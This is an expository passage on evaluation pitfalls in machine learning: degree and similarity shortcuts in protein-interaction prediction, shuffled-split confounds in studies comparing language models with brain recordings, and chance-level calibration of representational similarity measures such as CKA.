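If researchers split protein pairs at random, most proteins end up in both the training and the test data. If a protein appears in ten training pairs and all ten interact, a model can predict that the protein's test pairs interact too, regardless of the partner.

This works unusually well on HUANG, a human dataset of 6,690 pairs. Among its interacting pairs, a few proteins have very many partners and most have few, but the non-interacting pairs are spread evenly over the proteins. Most proteins therefore occur only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones.

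Bernett and colleagues estimated how far this shortcut could take a network. Of the interacting test pairs in HUANG, 87% contain a protein whose training pairs mostly interact. Of the non-interacting test pairs, 86% contain a protein whose training pairs mostly don't. Half the test pairs are of each kind, so the shortcut settles 86.5% of them on average. If a network gets all of these right and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

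$$0.865 + \tfrac12 \times 0.135 = 0.9325.$$

The same calculation works for two other human datasets. The RICHOUX-STRICT test set is designed to exclude proteins with many partners, so the shortcut should help less there.

| Dataset | Interacting pairs settled | Non-interacting pairs settled | Expected accuracy | Median published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 87% | 86% | 93.25% | 98.43% |
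| PAN | 92% | 90% | 95.5% | 96.82% |
| RICHOUX-STRICT | 40% | 51% | 72.75% | 77.29% |

When Bernett and colleagues retrained the methods, most scored close to the expected accuracy. On the HUANG and PAN datasets, these included two simple algorithms that don't use protein sequences. They link any two protein pairs that share a protein and spread the known labels along those links.

The published medians are higher. To reach 98.43% on HUANG, a network would have to get about 88% of the unsettled pairs right instead of half. Similar proteins in the training data could help with those pairs, as could proteins recorded only slightly more often in one class than the other. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the shortcut never fails, but it can fail when a pair combines a protein that usually interacts with one that usually doesn't.

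The imbalance is milder in GUO, the standard yeast dataset, where only 14% of the 2,497 proteins have pairs of just one kind. Even so, in *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning*, Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025) report that a baseline which learns only each protein's share of interacting pairs was competitive with more complex models. They recommend calculating the MCC separately for each protein. With a random split, this lowered scores to about the level of the ordinary MCC on proteins absent from the training data.

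### Training on a rewired network

A network could reach 93% on HUANG without using the shortcut, so the calculation alone doesn't show what the networks learned. Bernett and colleagues therefore replaced the interacting training pairs with random ones. If two proteins have $w_u$ and $w_v$ partners, the new network links them with probability

$$p_{uv} = \frac{w_u w_v}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For example, if the numbers of partners for all proteins add up to 10,000, a protein with 30 partners and one with 20 have a 6% chance of being linked. This method preserves each protein's number of partners only on average, while swapping links preserves it exactly. The test pairs were still real, so a model that needed to learn from true binding partners should have failed.

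Accuracy fell only slightly overall. The best deep network still reached 97% and the best simple baseline 89%. Scores on HUANG and PAN remained very high, as expected if the models relied on the shortcut. The same calculation on the rewired data gives 93% for HUANG and 94.5% for PAN, hardly less than before. The best network did better than that without any information about which proteins bind each other, so it probably also used weaker imbalances or other traces of how the negatives were chosen.

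SPRINT, an older algorithm, looks for short stretches of sequence that resemble those in known interacting pairs. Bernett and colleagues found that, after rewiring, it did poorly on small datasets but reached an area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) of 0.84 on large ones. Random scores give an AUPR of about 0.5 when half the pairs interact. They can't fully explain SPRINT's high performance on large datasets, because it doesn't use node degree directly. It may use degree indirectly, since a protein with many partners appears in many training pairs and its stretches of sequence have more chances to match.

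Rewiring shows that degree is enough for high accuracy on these datasets. The models may also learn from similarity between proteins or from genuine binding patterns in the real pairs, either of which could explain the small drop in accuracy after rewiring.

The same shortcut exists in drug discovery, where researchers predict which small molecules, called ligands, bind to which proteins. According to Bernett and colleagues, Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2023 that deep learning models for this task also rely on degree, and that a baseline with access only to the network of known bindings did equally well. Most proteins and ligands in the data had almost no positive or almost no negative examples. A new compound has no such record, so a model that depends on these records is of little use for predicting what it binds.

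### Keeping similar proteins apart

Park and Marcotte showed in 2012 that accuracy usually drops when one protein in a test pair is missing from the training data, and drops again when both are. But even when a protein is missing, the training data may contain a near-copy of it. Bernett and colleagues therefore split the yeast proteins, and separately the human proteins, into two halves with as little sequence similarity between them as possible. They trained on pairs within one half and tested on pairs within the other, and the accuracy of every method fell to chance or close to it.

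The split also reduced the amount of training data, but this can't be the main reason accuracy fell. Models trained on mixed pairs, with one protein from each half, had excellent accuracy on pairs within a half. For PAN, the mixed training set was even smaller, with 22,596 pairs instead of 31,212.

The experiment doesn't quite establish Bernett and colleagues' conclusion that similarity and degree are the only relevant features in these methods. Suppose a network had learned that one family of proteins binds a particular short sequence. The split would put most of that family in one half, so the pattern would be of little use for predicting interactions in the other. The results rule out learned binding patterns that carry over to unrelated proteins, but not patterns specific to particular families.

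Not every study finds that similarity matters this much. In 2024, *Pitfalls of machine learning models for protein–protein interaction networks* reported that a sequence network performed consistently across tests with different degrees of similarity between training and test proteins. But the network's AUPR was 0.68, so its results don't explain the near-perfect scores elsewhere.

For future work, Bernett and colleagues built a "gold standard" dataset from three groups of human proteins. The groups share no proteins and have low similarity to each other, and redundant sequences are removed at a threshold of 40%. Each protein has about as many negative pairs as positive ones, so models can't use its degree as a shortcut. The best of the original methods reached 56%, which is probably a small real effect, although Bernett and colleagues describe all the results as random. With 52,048 test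 pairs, the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points before allowing for shared proteins.

### The plateau near 65%

The original methods mostly learned from the labelled pairs alone. Newer ones start from protein language models such as ESM-2, which were trained on millions of sequences without interaction labels. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction*, gave ESM-2 embeddings to several networks and tested them on the gold standard. One simple network from the earlier study improved from about 52% to 63%, and D-SCRIPT, a more complex one, from 50% to 63%. The best, TUnA, reached 64.5%. Other groups had reported between 61% and 65% with quite different designs, so the embeddings seem to matter more than the network design.

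The improvement doesn't seem to come from finding binding sites. Averaging the embedding over the whole protein, which removes most information about position, made little difference to accuracy. Some of the networks compute an internal grid that supposedly shows which parts of the two proteins touch. Reim and colleagues compared 11 of these grids with experimentally determined structures and found little resemblance, though a few important positions stood out.

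Later models have performed at about the same level. *PLM-interact* (Liu, Young and colleagues, 2025) retrained ESM-2 to read both proteins together and reached an AUROC of 0.70, the same as TUnA. *Dual Cross-Attention Network for Hierarchical Feature Fusion in Protein-Protein Interaction Prediction* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the predicted structure of each protein, and its model scored 98.57% on the yeast data but 64.3% on the gold standard. The two datasets differ in more than leakage, so leakage may not account for the whole gap, but the yeast score is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar proteins.

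Lu and colleagues conclude that their model's advantage doesn't come from dataset biases. On the gold standard, it is no more accurate than TUnA, which they list at 65.0%, but its AUPR is higher (0.743 against 0.690). The highest accuracy that Reim and colleagues mention is 68%, from a model that combines sequence embeddings with text about each protein. That text might mention known partners, which would be another form of leakage.

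An accuracy of 65% is well above chance but not much use for searching all possible pairs. Suppose one pair in 200 interacts, and a model is right about 65% of interacting pairs and 65% of the others. Among 20,000 pairs, it would find 65 of the 100 interactions and wrongly predict another 6,965.

Even this figure may be slightly inflated. In *Addendum*, a follow-up to their paper on the data-splitting tool DataSAIL, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) measured how much information leaks between the parts of the gold standard, which Blumenthal had helped to create. The leakage score was 0.364, compared with 0.047 for a split made by DataSAIL. The comparison favours DataSAIL, which is designed to minimise this score. The researchers didn't retrain any models, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Protein–ligand data provide other evidence that a 40% threshold is too lenient. *Evaluating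 generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) found that it misses many proteins from the same family with the same fold and binding pocket.

### Species and location as further shortcuts

Adding data from other species seems to raise performance far above this plateau, but it can introduce a new shortcut. In *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists*, Hallee, Peleg and colleagues (2025) made negative examples by shuffling the pairs in BioGRID, a database covering many species. Only about 31% of the shuffled pairs came from a single species, compared with nearly all of the real interactions. A model that perfectly detected whether two proteins came from the same species would therefore classify nearly all the positives and 69% of the negatives correctly, or about 85% of pairs overall, without using any information about binding.

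A simple classifier trained on protein language model embeddings could usually predict whether two proteins came from the same species, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 0.87. A transformer with random weights still gave a score of more than 0.7, so much of the information is already in the raw sequences.

Hallee and colleagues then trained networks with each kind of negative. Networks trained with random negatives had an average MCC of 0.71 on similar data but 0.23 on a test set with only same-species negatives. Networks trained with same-species negatives scored 0.34 on that test set. The best of them reached 0.37, compared with about 0.30 for the best models on the human gold standard. This suggests that data from more species help, though the two test sets aren't directly comparable.

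Location in the cell could explain part of the remaining performance. Hallee and colleagues had found in earlier work that embeddings contain information about a protein's location, and interacting proteins are in the same place more often than random pairs are. Neither using same-species negatives nor matching node degree removes this difference. Shared location is real biological information, but a model could therefore score above chance by recognising it without having learned what makes proteins bind.

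### When similarity is legitimate evidence

Related proteins often bind related partners because they inherited the same binding sites, so it is reasonable to infer a protein's interactions from those of its relatives. The imbalance in HUANG, by contrast, comes from how researchers chose the negatives and would disappear if they chose them differently.

Whether similarity counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. A biologist who wants to fill gaps in the network of well-studied human proteins will mostly ask about proteins with known relatives, so a test set without relatives would underestimate how well the model works for them. The negatives still need to match the positives in node degree. The model should also beat a similarity-based method that takes little compute. Bernett and colleagues found that random forests and SPRINT did about as well as deep networks on the larger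 datasets.

Predicting interactions in another species is an intermediate case. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *A paired sequence language model for protein-protein interaction modeling*, trained their model, PPLM-PPI, on human pairs. Its AUPR was 0.92 for mouse and 0.75 for yeast, where random scores would give about 0.09 because only one pair in 11 interacts. Mouse proteins have much closer human relatives than yeast proteins do, so similarity probably explains some of this difference. Liu, Chen and Zhang report strong performance at every level of similarity and conclude that the model doesn't depend on shortcuts. In the PLM-interact study, by contrast, both PLM-interact and TUnA improved as similarity to the training proteins increased.

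Similarity to other proteins doesn't help predict what a mutation does, because a mutated protein has the same relatives and known partners as the original and may differ by only one letter of its sequence. The PLM-interact study collected 6,979 mutations known to strengthen or weaken an interaction. Four models trained only to predict interactions, including PLM-interact and TUnA, did little better than chance at distinguishing the strengthening mutations from the weakening ones, even though some of the proteins were in their training data. This is more direct evidence than the results on stricter data splits that these models have learned little about binding sites. Retraining all of PLM-interact on mutation data improved its AUROC by 36%, so a language model can learn something about the effects of mutations if it must do so to fit its training data.

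The strict split is the right test for newly designed proteins, and for natural ones without studied relatives, because predictions for them can't rely on similarity to studied proteins. Evolution may still provide evidence about specific pairs in these cases. If a mutation changes one protein's binding site, a matching change in its partner can restore the fit, so the two sequences tend to change together across species. Malbranke, Zalaffi and Bitbol (2026), in *ProteomeLM*, trained a language model on the complete sets of proteins of many species and report that it detects interactions without interaction labels. Without those labels, the model can't have memorised which proteins have mostly positive pairs in a training set, but it may still confuse binding with shared function.

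*Sequence-based protein-protein interaction prediction and its applications in drug discovery* (2025) recommends test sets of interactions not yet in public databases, as in the CASP competition for protein structure prediction. This would keep the answers out of the models' training data, but the test proteins could still be similar to known ones. The organisers could report results separately for proteins with and without close relatives in the databases, so that biologists could look up the accuracy for the kind of protein they study.

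## Confound models in comparisons of language models with brain recordings

Neighbouring moments in a brain recording can inflate test scores just as similar proteins do. This problem affects some well-known evidence that language models process language as people do.

### How neural encoding works

In a neural encoding study, volunteers read or listen to a text while a machine records their brain activity, and the researcher runs the same text through a language model. For each voxel or electrode, the researcher then fits a linear regression,

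$$\hat{y}_t = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_{tj},$$

where $x_{tj}$ is the model's $j$-th activation for piece $t$ of the text (such as a word or a sentence) and $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted brain response. Only the weights $w$ are fitted. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses on parts of the recording that the regression was not fitted to.

Because recordings are noisy, researchers often divide this correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any predictor could reach. A model can therefore score 100% with a low raw correlation. If the ceiling is 0.32, for example, a model with a perfect score predicts about 10% of the variance in the responses.

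Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models on three datasets:

- Pereira2018, in which ten people read passages of three or four sentences in an MRI scanner, one sentence at a time;
- Fedorenko2016, in which electrodes recorded the brain activity of five people as they read 52 sentences of eight words, one word at a time;
- Blank2014, in which five people listened to eight stories in a scanner that took an image every two seconds.

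GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model from OpenAI released in 2019, performed best overall. It reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on the first two datasets and 32% on Blank2014. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, with an average correlation of 0.44. Models with random weights scored well above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that a model's architecture contributes substantially to its resemblance to the brain.

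### A model that contains no language

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, repeated the analysis and traced much of the result to how the 2021 study divided the data. Idan Blank co-wrote both papers.

The 2021 study used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training or test data at random, so the second sentence of a passage can be in the test data while the first and third are in the training data. A contiguous split holds out whole passages, or whole sentences or stories in the other two datasets. The choice of split matters because brain responses a few seconds apart are similar for reasons that have little to do with the text, such as slow changes in a person's alertness.

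To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM). It encodes only that nearby moments in the same passage are similar and that moments in different passages are unrelated, so it contains no information about words.

A small version shows how this can predict brain activity. Give every sentence in the dataset its own feature, which is 1 for that sentence, 0.5 for its neighbours in the passage and 0 for all other sentences. On the three features that belong to it, a passage of three sentences then looks like this:

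$$(1,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad (0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5), \qquad (0,\ 0.5,\ 1).$$

Suppose the first and third sentences are in the training data, with responses $y_1$ and $y_3$ measured as differences from the overall average. A ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 predicts $(y_1+y_3)/2$ for the second sentence, which is the average of its neighbours' responses. If the whole passage is held out, its three features are zero for every training sentence, so the regression gives them no weight and predicts the overall average.

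The real OASM uses a bell-shaped curve instead of the values 1 and 0.5. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 widths for the curve and kept the best, because they also kept the best of GPT2-XL's 48 layers.

With shuffled splits, OASM matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets. GPT2-XL was never significantly better, regardless of how the experimenters extracted its activations or whether they penalised large regression weights. The gap was widest on Blank2014, where OASM explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL in an earlier version of the study, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024).

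With contiguous splits, OASM necessarily scored zero. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero. The p-value was 0.00098 (1/1,024) on Pereira2018 and 0.03125 (1/32) on Fedorenko2016, the smallest this test can give with ten and five participants respectively. GPT2-XL therefore outscored OASM in every participant, so its activations contain something that generalises to new passages.

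### How much variance two models share

OASM could match GPT2-XL's score by predicting different parts of the brain response. To find out how much the two predictions overlap, Hadidi and colleagues used variance partitioning. Let $L$ be the language model, $M$ the simple model and $M{+}L$ a regression that uses both. The share of the language model's success that the simple model accounts for is

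$$\Omega = \left[1 - \max\left(\frac{R^2_{M+L} - R^2_M}{R^2_L},\ 0\right)\right] \times 100\%,$$

where each $R^2$ is measured on held-out data. The numerator is what the language model adds to the simple one. If the combined regression does worse than the language model alone because of overfitting, the language model's own score takes its place. (The published formula has "min" in place of "max", but the accompanying text describes this version.)

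Feghhi and colleagues give figures for one of the two experiments in Pereira2018, with contiguous splits. GPT2-XL alone had an $R^2$ of 0.0315. A simple model containing only each sentence's length and its position in the passage had 0.0147, and the two together had 0.0340. GPT2-XL therefore added 0.0193, so

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{0.0340 - 0.0147}{0.0315} \approx 39\%.$$

GPT2-XL predicts only about 3% of the variance in these brain recordings, and sentence length and position account for about two fifths of that.

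With shuffled splits, OASM accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's success on Pereira2018, over 50% on Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% on Blank2014. Adding GPT2-XL to OASM significantly improved predictions for about 20% of voxels and 30% of electrodes, but for none of the 60 brain regions in Blank2014.

A high $\Omega$ means that two models predict the same variance, but it doesn't identify the cause. Sentences in the same passage are about the same topic, so some of OASM's success probably reflects the brain's response to meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a shuffled split can't separate that response from closeness in time.

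### Layers and rankings that changed with the split

Shuffled splits raise some scores more than others, which can invalidate comparisons between layers or models. On Pereira2018, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on the method used to extract activations. On Blank2014, the correlation was negative for two of the three extraction methods. It was positive for all three only on Fedorenko2016, at 0.52 to 0.61, perhaps because electrode recordings change faster than MRI signals.

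The 2021 paper reports that middle-to-late layers did best on Pereira2018, but Feghhi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the scores its authors released online and could not explain the difference.

Hadidi and colleagues then compared more than 40 models using contiguous splits. In the 2021 study, the GPT-2 models had done better than both bidirectional transformers such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of each word, and recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. Neither advantage was consistent in the new comparison.

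The extraction method had also favoured GPT-2. A scan in Pereira2018 covers a whole sentence, so researchers have to reduce the activations of many tokens to one set of numbers. The 2021 study used only the last token, which is always a full stop. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. A bidirectional model can spread that information over all the tokens, so using a single token probably loses more. With the last token, 51.1% of the comparisons between the two kinds of transformer significantly favoured the left-to-right model. With the average or the sum of all tokens, fewer than 10% did.

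The correlation with next-word prediction also depended on the choice of models. With contiguous splits, it was significant only if the comparison included static word vectors, such as word2vec's, which ignore context. These do poorly on both tasks, and two such models are enough to create a correlation. For example, if the scores of 34 models on the two tasks are uncorrelated, adding two models that score five standard deviations below their average on both tasks raises the correlation from zero to about 0.58.

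Static word vectors had the same effect on the agreement between datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that models that scored high on one dataset tended to score high on the others, and argued that this ruled out quirks of a single dataset. Without the static vectors, only one of nine correlations between datasets was significant under contiguous splits. All nine were significant under shuffled splits, so the shuffling probably produced much of the agreement.

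Next-word prediction may still be related to brain responses despite these failures. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the three datasets, which are small, and note that studies with more data and longer stories often do find the correlation. Even then, the correlation wouldn't necessarily mean that the brain predicts words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) suggest instead that good next-word predictors fit brain data because they have learned generally useful features of language.

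### Position and word rate

A contiguous split removes the advantage of having neighbours in the training data, but other simple explanations remain. Activity at many electrodes in Fedorenko2016 rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and in Blank2014 the signal changes at the start of each story. Any model that encodes position can predict these patterns in new sentences and stories.

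Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second simple model from position and word rate. For Pereira2018, it contains the sentence's position in the passage and its word count. For Blank2014, it contains the time since the story began, up to some limit, and the number of words in each two-second stretch. For Fedorenko2016, where words appear one at a time, it contains only the word's position in the sentence.

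In every dataset, this model accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict, and adding the untrained network didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region. As with the random-weight baselines for probes, an untrained network's activations still reflect properties of its input.

Feghhi and colleagues explain how it does so. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token according to its position. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but they are the same for every text, so sentences in the same place in their passages get similar activations. Sentence length enters through GELU, the function that GPT-2 applies inside each layer, which reduces most negative numbers to nearly zero. If its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0, its outputs have a mean of

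$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.28.$$

This sums to about 2.8 over a ten-token sentence and 5.6 over a twenty-token one, so a linear regression can predict sentence length from the summed activations of a random network.

The high scores of untrained models encouraged AlKhamissi and colleagues to propose thinking of the brain's language system as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder. They designed a new untrained architecture that reportedly matched brain data very well, but their study also used shuffled splits. The new results remove the main reason for the proposal, at least on these datasets.

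For the trained GPT2-XL, Hadidi and colleagues added GloVe, a set of static word vectors, to the simple model for Pereira2018. They left it out for the other two datasets because it didn't help.

| Dataset | Simple model | Share of trained GPT2-XL's success accounted for | Where GPT2-XL adds significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Position, word rate and GloVe | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
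| Fedorenko2016 | Position | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | Position and word rate | nearly 100% | no regions |

Three other language models gave similar results. The figure for Blank2014 means little, because $\Omega$ is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, and Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL did no better than chance on that dataset with contiguous splits.

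The simple model also overlaps with the linguistic features that researchers want to study. On Pereira2018, position and word rate accounted for about 55% of GloVe's success. They also accounted for over 80% of the success of a syntax representation, which averages GPT2-XL's activations over sentences that share a grammatical structure but have different content words. This dataset is therefore a poor choice for testing whether brain responses follow grammar or word meaning.

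The rise in activity over each sentence in Fedorenko2016 may occur because the reader is building up its meaning. If so, subtracting everything that position predicts also removes part of the response to language. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the brain is responding to position, to content that varies with position, or to both.

### What the critique leaves standing

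Most studies in this field do not use shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight that did, only one of which clearly reported it. Seven of the eight used the datasets from the 2021 paper. Of 28 studies on other datasets, only one used shuffled splits.

The 2021 finding that contextual models predict brain responses better than static word vectors also held on all three datasets. But position could explain much of this advantage on two of them, because static vectors contain no information about position, and the position and word-rate model rivalled the contextual models on Fedorenko2016 and beat them on Blank2014. The advantage is hard to explain this way on Pereira2018, where the position and word-rate model did no better than static vectors.

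The new analysis may also underestimate language models. A regression on 1,600 activations overfits more easily than one on a few simple features, especially when the measurements are few and noisy. The study also covers only the brain areas that respond most strongly to language, where position and word rate may be unusually good predictors.

Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged a different error in the notes to their published code. They had given the models all the sentences on a topic as context, in a fixed order, whereas participants read the passages in random order. They report that correcting this hardly changes the scores, which answers the question about context but not the one about shuffled splits.

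### Evidence with other controls

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used models trained on protein sequences as a control. These models have architectures similar to BERT's and the same training task, filling in missing tokens. On 243 sentences from Pereira2018, the protein models scored at most 0.03, while the worst model trained on text scored 0.23. So training a transformer on any data is not enough to reach the scores of models trained on text.

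The comparison is less strict than it looks because the protein models' vocabulary consists mainly of letters for amino acids, so an English sentence may reach them as little more than a row of unknown symbols. A model trained on English text with the words in random order would be a closer match. Parra doesn't say whether the five-fold cross-validation kept each passage within a single fold, and if it didn't, the text models' scores may be inflated. Parra also found that removing positional information from the text models lowered their scores by up to 0.4. This fits the critique quite well, since we would expect such a drop if position itself predicts the responses.

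Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, controlled for simpler information by scrambling the input. Eight people had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in a scanner at one word every half second, so each two-second scan covers four words and word rate can't explain any differences. Merlin and Toneva gave GPT-2 models the same text in 20-word windows, either in the right order or scrambled. Scrambling made the predictions of brain activity less accurate, especially in language areas, but the scrambled versions still predicted activity there, so a good part of the match doesn't depend on word order.

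To see whether the rest came only from next-word prediction, Merlin and Toneva trained a second version of each model on other parts of the chapter. They stopped training when scrambling harmed the second version's next-word prediction about as much as the original's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scrambling lowers the original model's brain score from 0.10 to 0.08 and the second version's from 0.13 to 0.09. The second version loses 0.02 more. Scrambling leaves the words and their place in the story unchanged, and it harms next-word prediction about equally in both versions, so something else must explain the extra 0.02.

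Merlin and Toneva found such a remainder in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, and suggest that it reflects meaning or grammar that spans several words. Their calculation assumes that brain scores rise linearly with next-word prediction. They support this assumption with the 2021 study, whose correlation did not hold up, and with a correlation of 0.61 in their own data. The remainder shrank in larger models, which they attribute to having too little text to train those models on.

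Evidence from a different kind of recording suggests that training matters more than the three original datasets imply. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, to record three people as they each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Trained models matched the recordings, while untrained ones matched them very poorly. This is consistent with the critique, because the models usually received the 50 words up to the one being tested. That kept the tested word at about the same place in the input and gave an untrained network little information about position to pass on.

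The first layers of the trained models best matched early brain responses, and the deeper layers best matched later ones. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. A fixed property such as word rate wouldn't obviously produce this order. But deeper layers combine more context, so the order could arise in any system that starts with single words and gradually combines them.

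*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed models through training. After about 10 billion tokens, the models suddenly got better at predicting activity in the left hemisphere relative to the right. The left hemisphere is dominant for language in most people. The change coincided with the models' mastery of grammatical form, but not with their progress in arithmetic or in an artificial language of nested brackets. Taking the difference between hemispheres cancels anything that predicts both equally well, so position or word rate could explain the result only if it affected the left hemisphere more and the models learned to represent it at the same point.

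All of these studies measure correlations. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that only manipulation can test whether a model and a person work in the same way. They cite a case from vision research in which changing the images showed that a network's match with brain activity came largely from the backgrounds rather than the objects.

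*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that language models altered so that they no longer predicted brain activity well did worse on language tasks than matched controls. It concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler reading is that brain activity depends on what words mean and how they fit together, so removing the information that predicts it from a model also removes information that the language tasks require. That would be true even if the brain and the model used this information in completely different ways.

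## Calibrated measures of similarity between networks

Researchers compare neural networks with brains and with each other. To compare two networks, they give both the same items and measure how similar the embeddings are. On one popular measure, two unrelated networks can score 0.5 out of 1 just because they are large, so if larger networks seem more alike, the measure may be the reason.

### Two measures of similarity

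The embeddings of two networks usually have different numbers of dimensions, and there is no reason to expect the first coordinate in one to correspond to the first in the other. Measures of similarity therefore compare how items relate to one another within each network.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this with inner products. Let $X$ be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension, and let $Y$ be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's mean,

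$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one embedding is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. CKA is a global measure, because every pair of items contributes to it, however far apart they are.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure of similarity. It finds each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, calculates the share that appear in both lists, and averages this share over all items. With $k = 10$, an item with three neighbours in common scores 0.3. The measure depends on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are.

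### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are $n \times p$ matrices of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with one row per item, and ignore the small effect of subtracting the means. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its expected square is $n$. There are $p^2$ entries, so the numerator is about $np^2$.

In $X^\top X$, the $p(p-1)$ entries off the diagonal also have an expected square of $n$. The $p$ entries on the diagonal are sums of $n$ squares, and their expected square is $n^2 + 2n$. Together these make $np(n+p+1)$, so for unrelated networks

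$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np(n+p+1)} = \frac{p}{n+p+1}.$$

With 1,000 items, this gives 0.09 for 100 dimensions, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.91 for 10,000. In a space with many more dimensions than items, the items are nearly perpendicular, so each one resembles only itself, and any two such embeddings have nearly the same pattern of similarities between items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove for a simple Gaussian model that CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, even if the true similarity is low.

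Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so $p$ in the formula becomes an effective number of dimensions, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. A network with 4,096 dimensions but an effective number of 50 has a chance level of only about 0.05 on 1,000 items. Researchers therefore can't infer the chance level from a network's width and have to measure it.

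The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the width of the networks. If two networks are unrelated, each of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours in one has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being a neighbour in the other. For $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$ items, the chance level is about 0.01.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its recalibration

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. The main evidence was that more capable vision and language models had more similar representations.

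More capable models also tend to be wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They tend to be deeper too, so there are more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score will be by chance. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but greater depth still raises the best score expected by chance.

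Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a permutation test. They shuffle the items in one model, so that a photograph's embedding is paired with a random caption's, and use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers. They then recalculate every layer comparison and keep the highest score. After several hundred shuffles, the 95th percentile of these highest scores gives a threshold $\tau$ (computed with the real score included), and the calibrated score is

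$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 and a CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.16 both give a calibrated score of 0.17. It is important to shuffle before choosing the best layers, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, deeper models still had an advantage.

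They repeated the original comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
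| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears while the local one remains. They found the same pattern with videos and their captions. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

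Although the trend disappeared, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, most of them at p ≈ 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero either, but it is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs reuse the same 29 models.

### Whether the layer correction removes too much

Unbiased CKA already subtracts the similarity that comes from width, but its correlation with capability was 0.65 before calibration. The drop to −0.01 afterward is therefore probably due to how the calibration handles the choice of layers.

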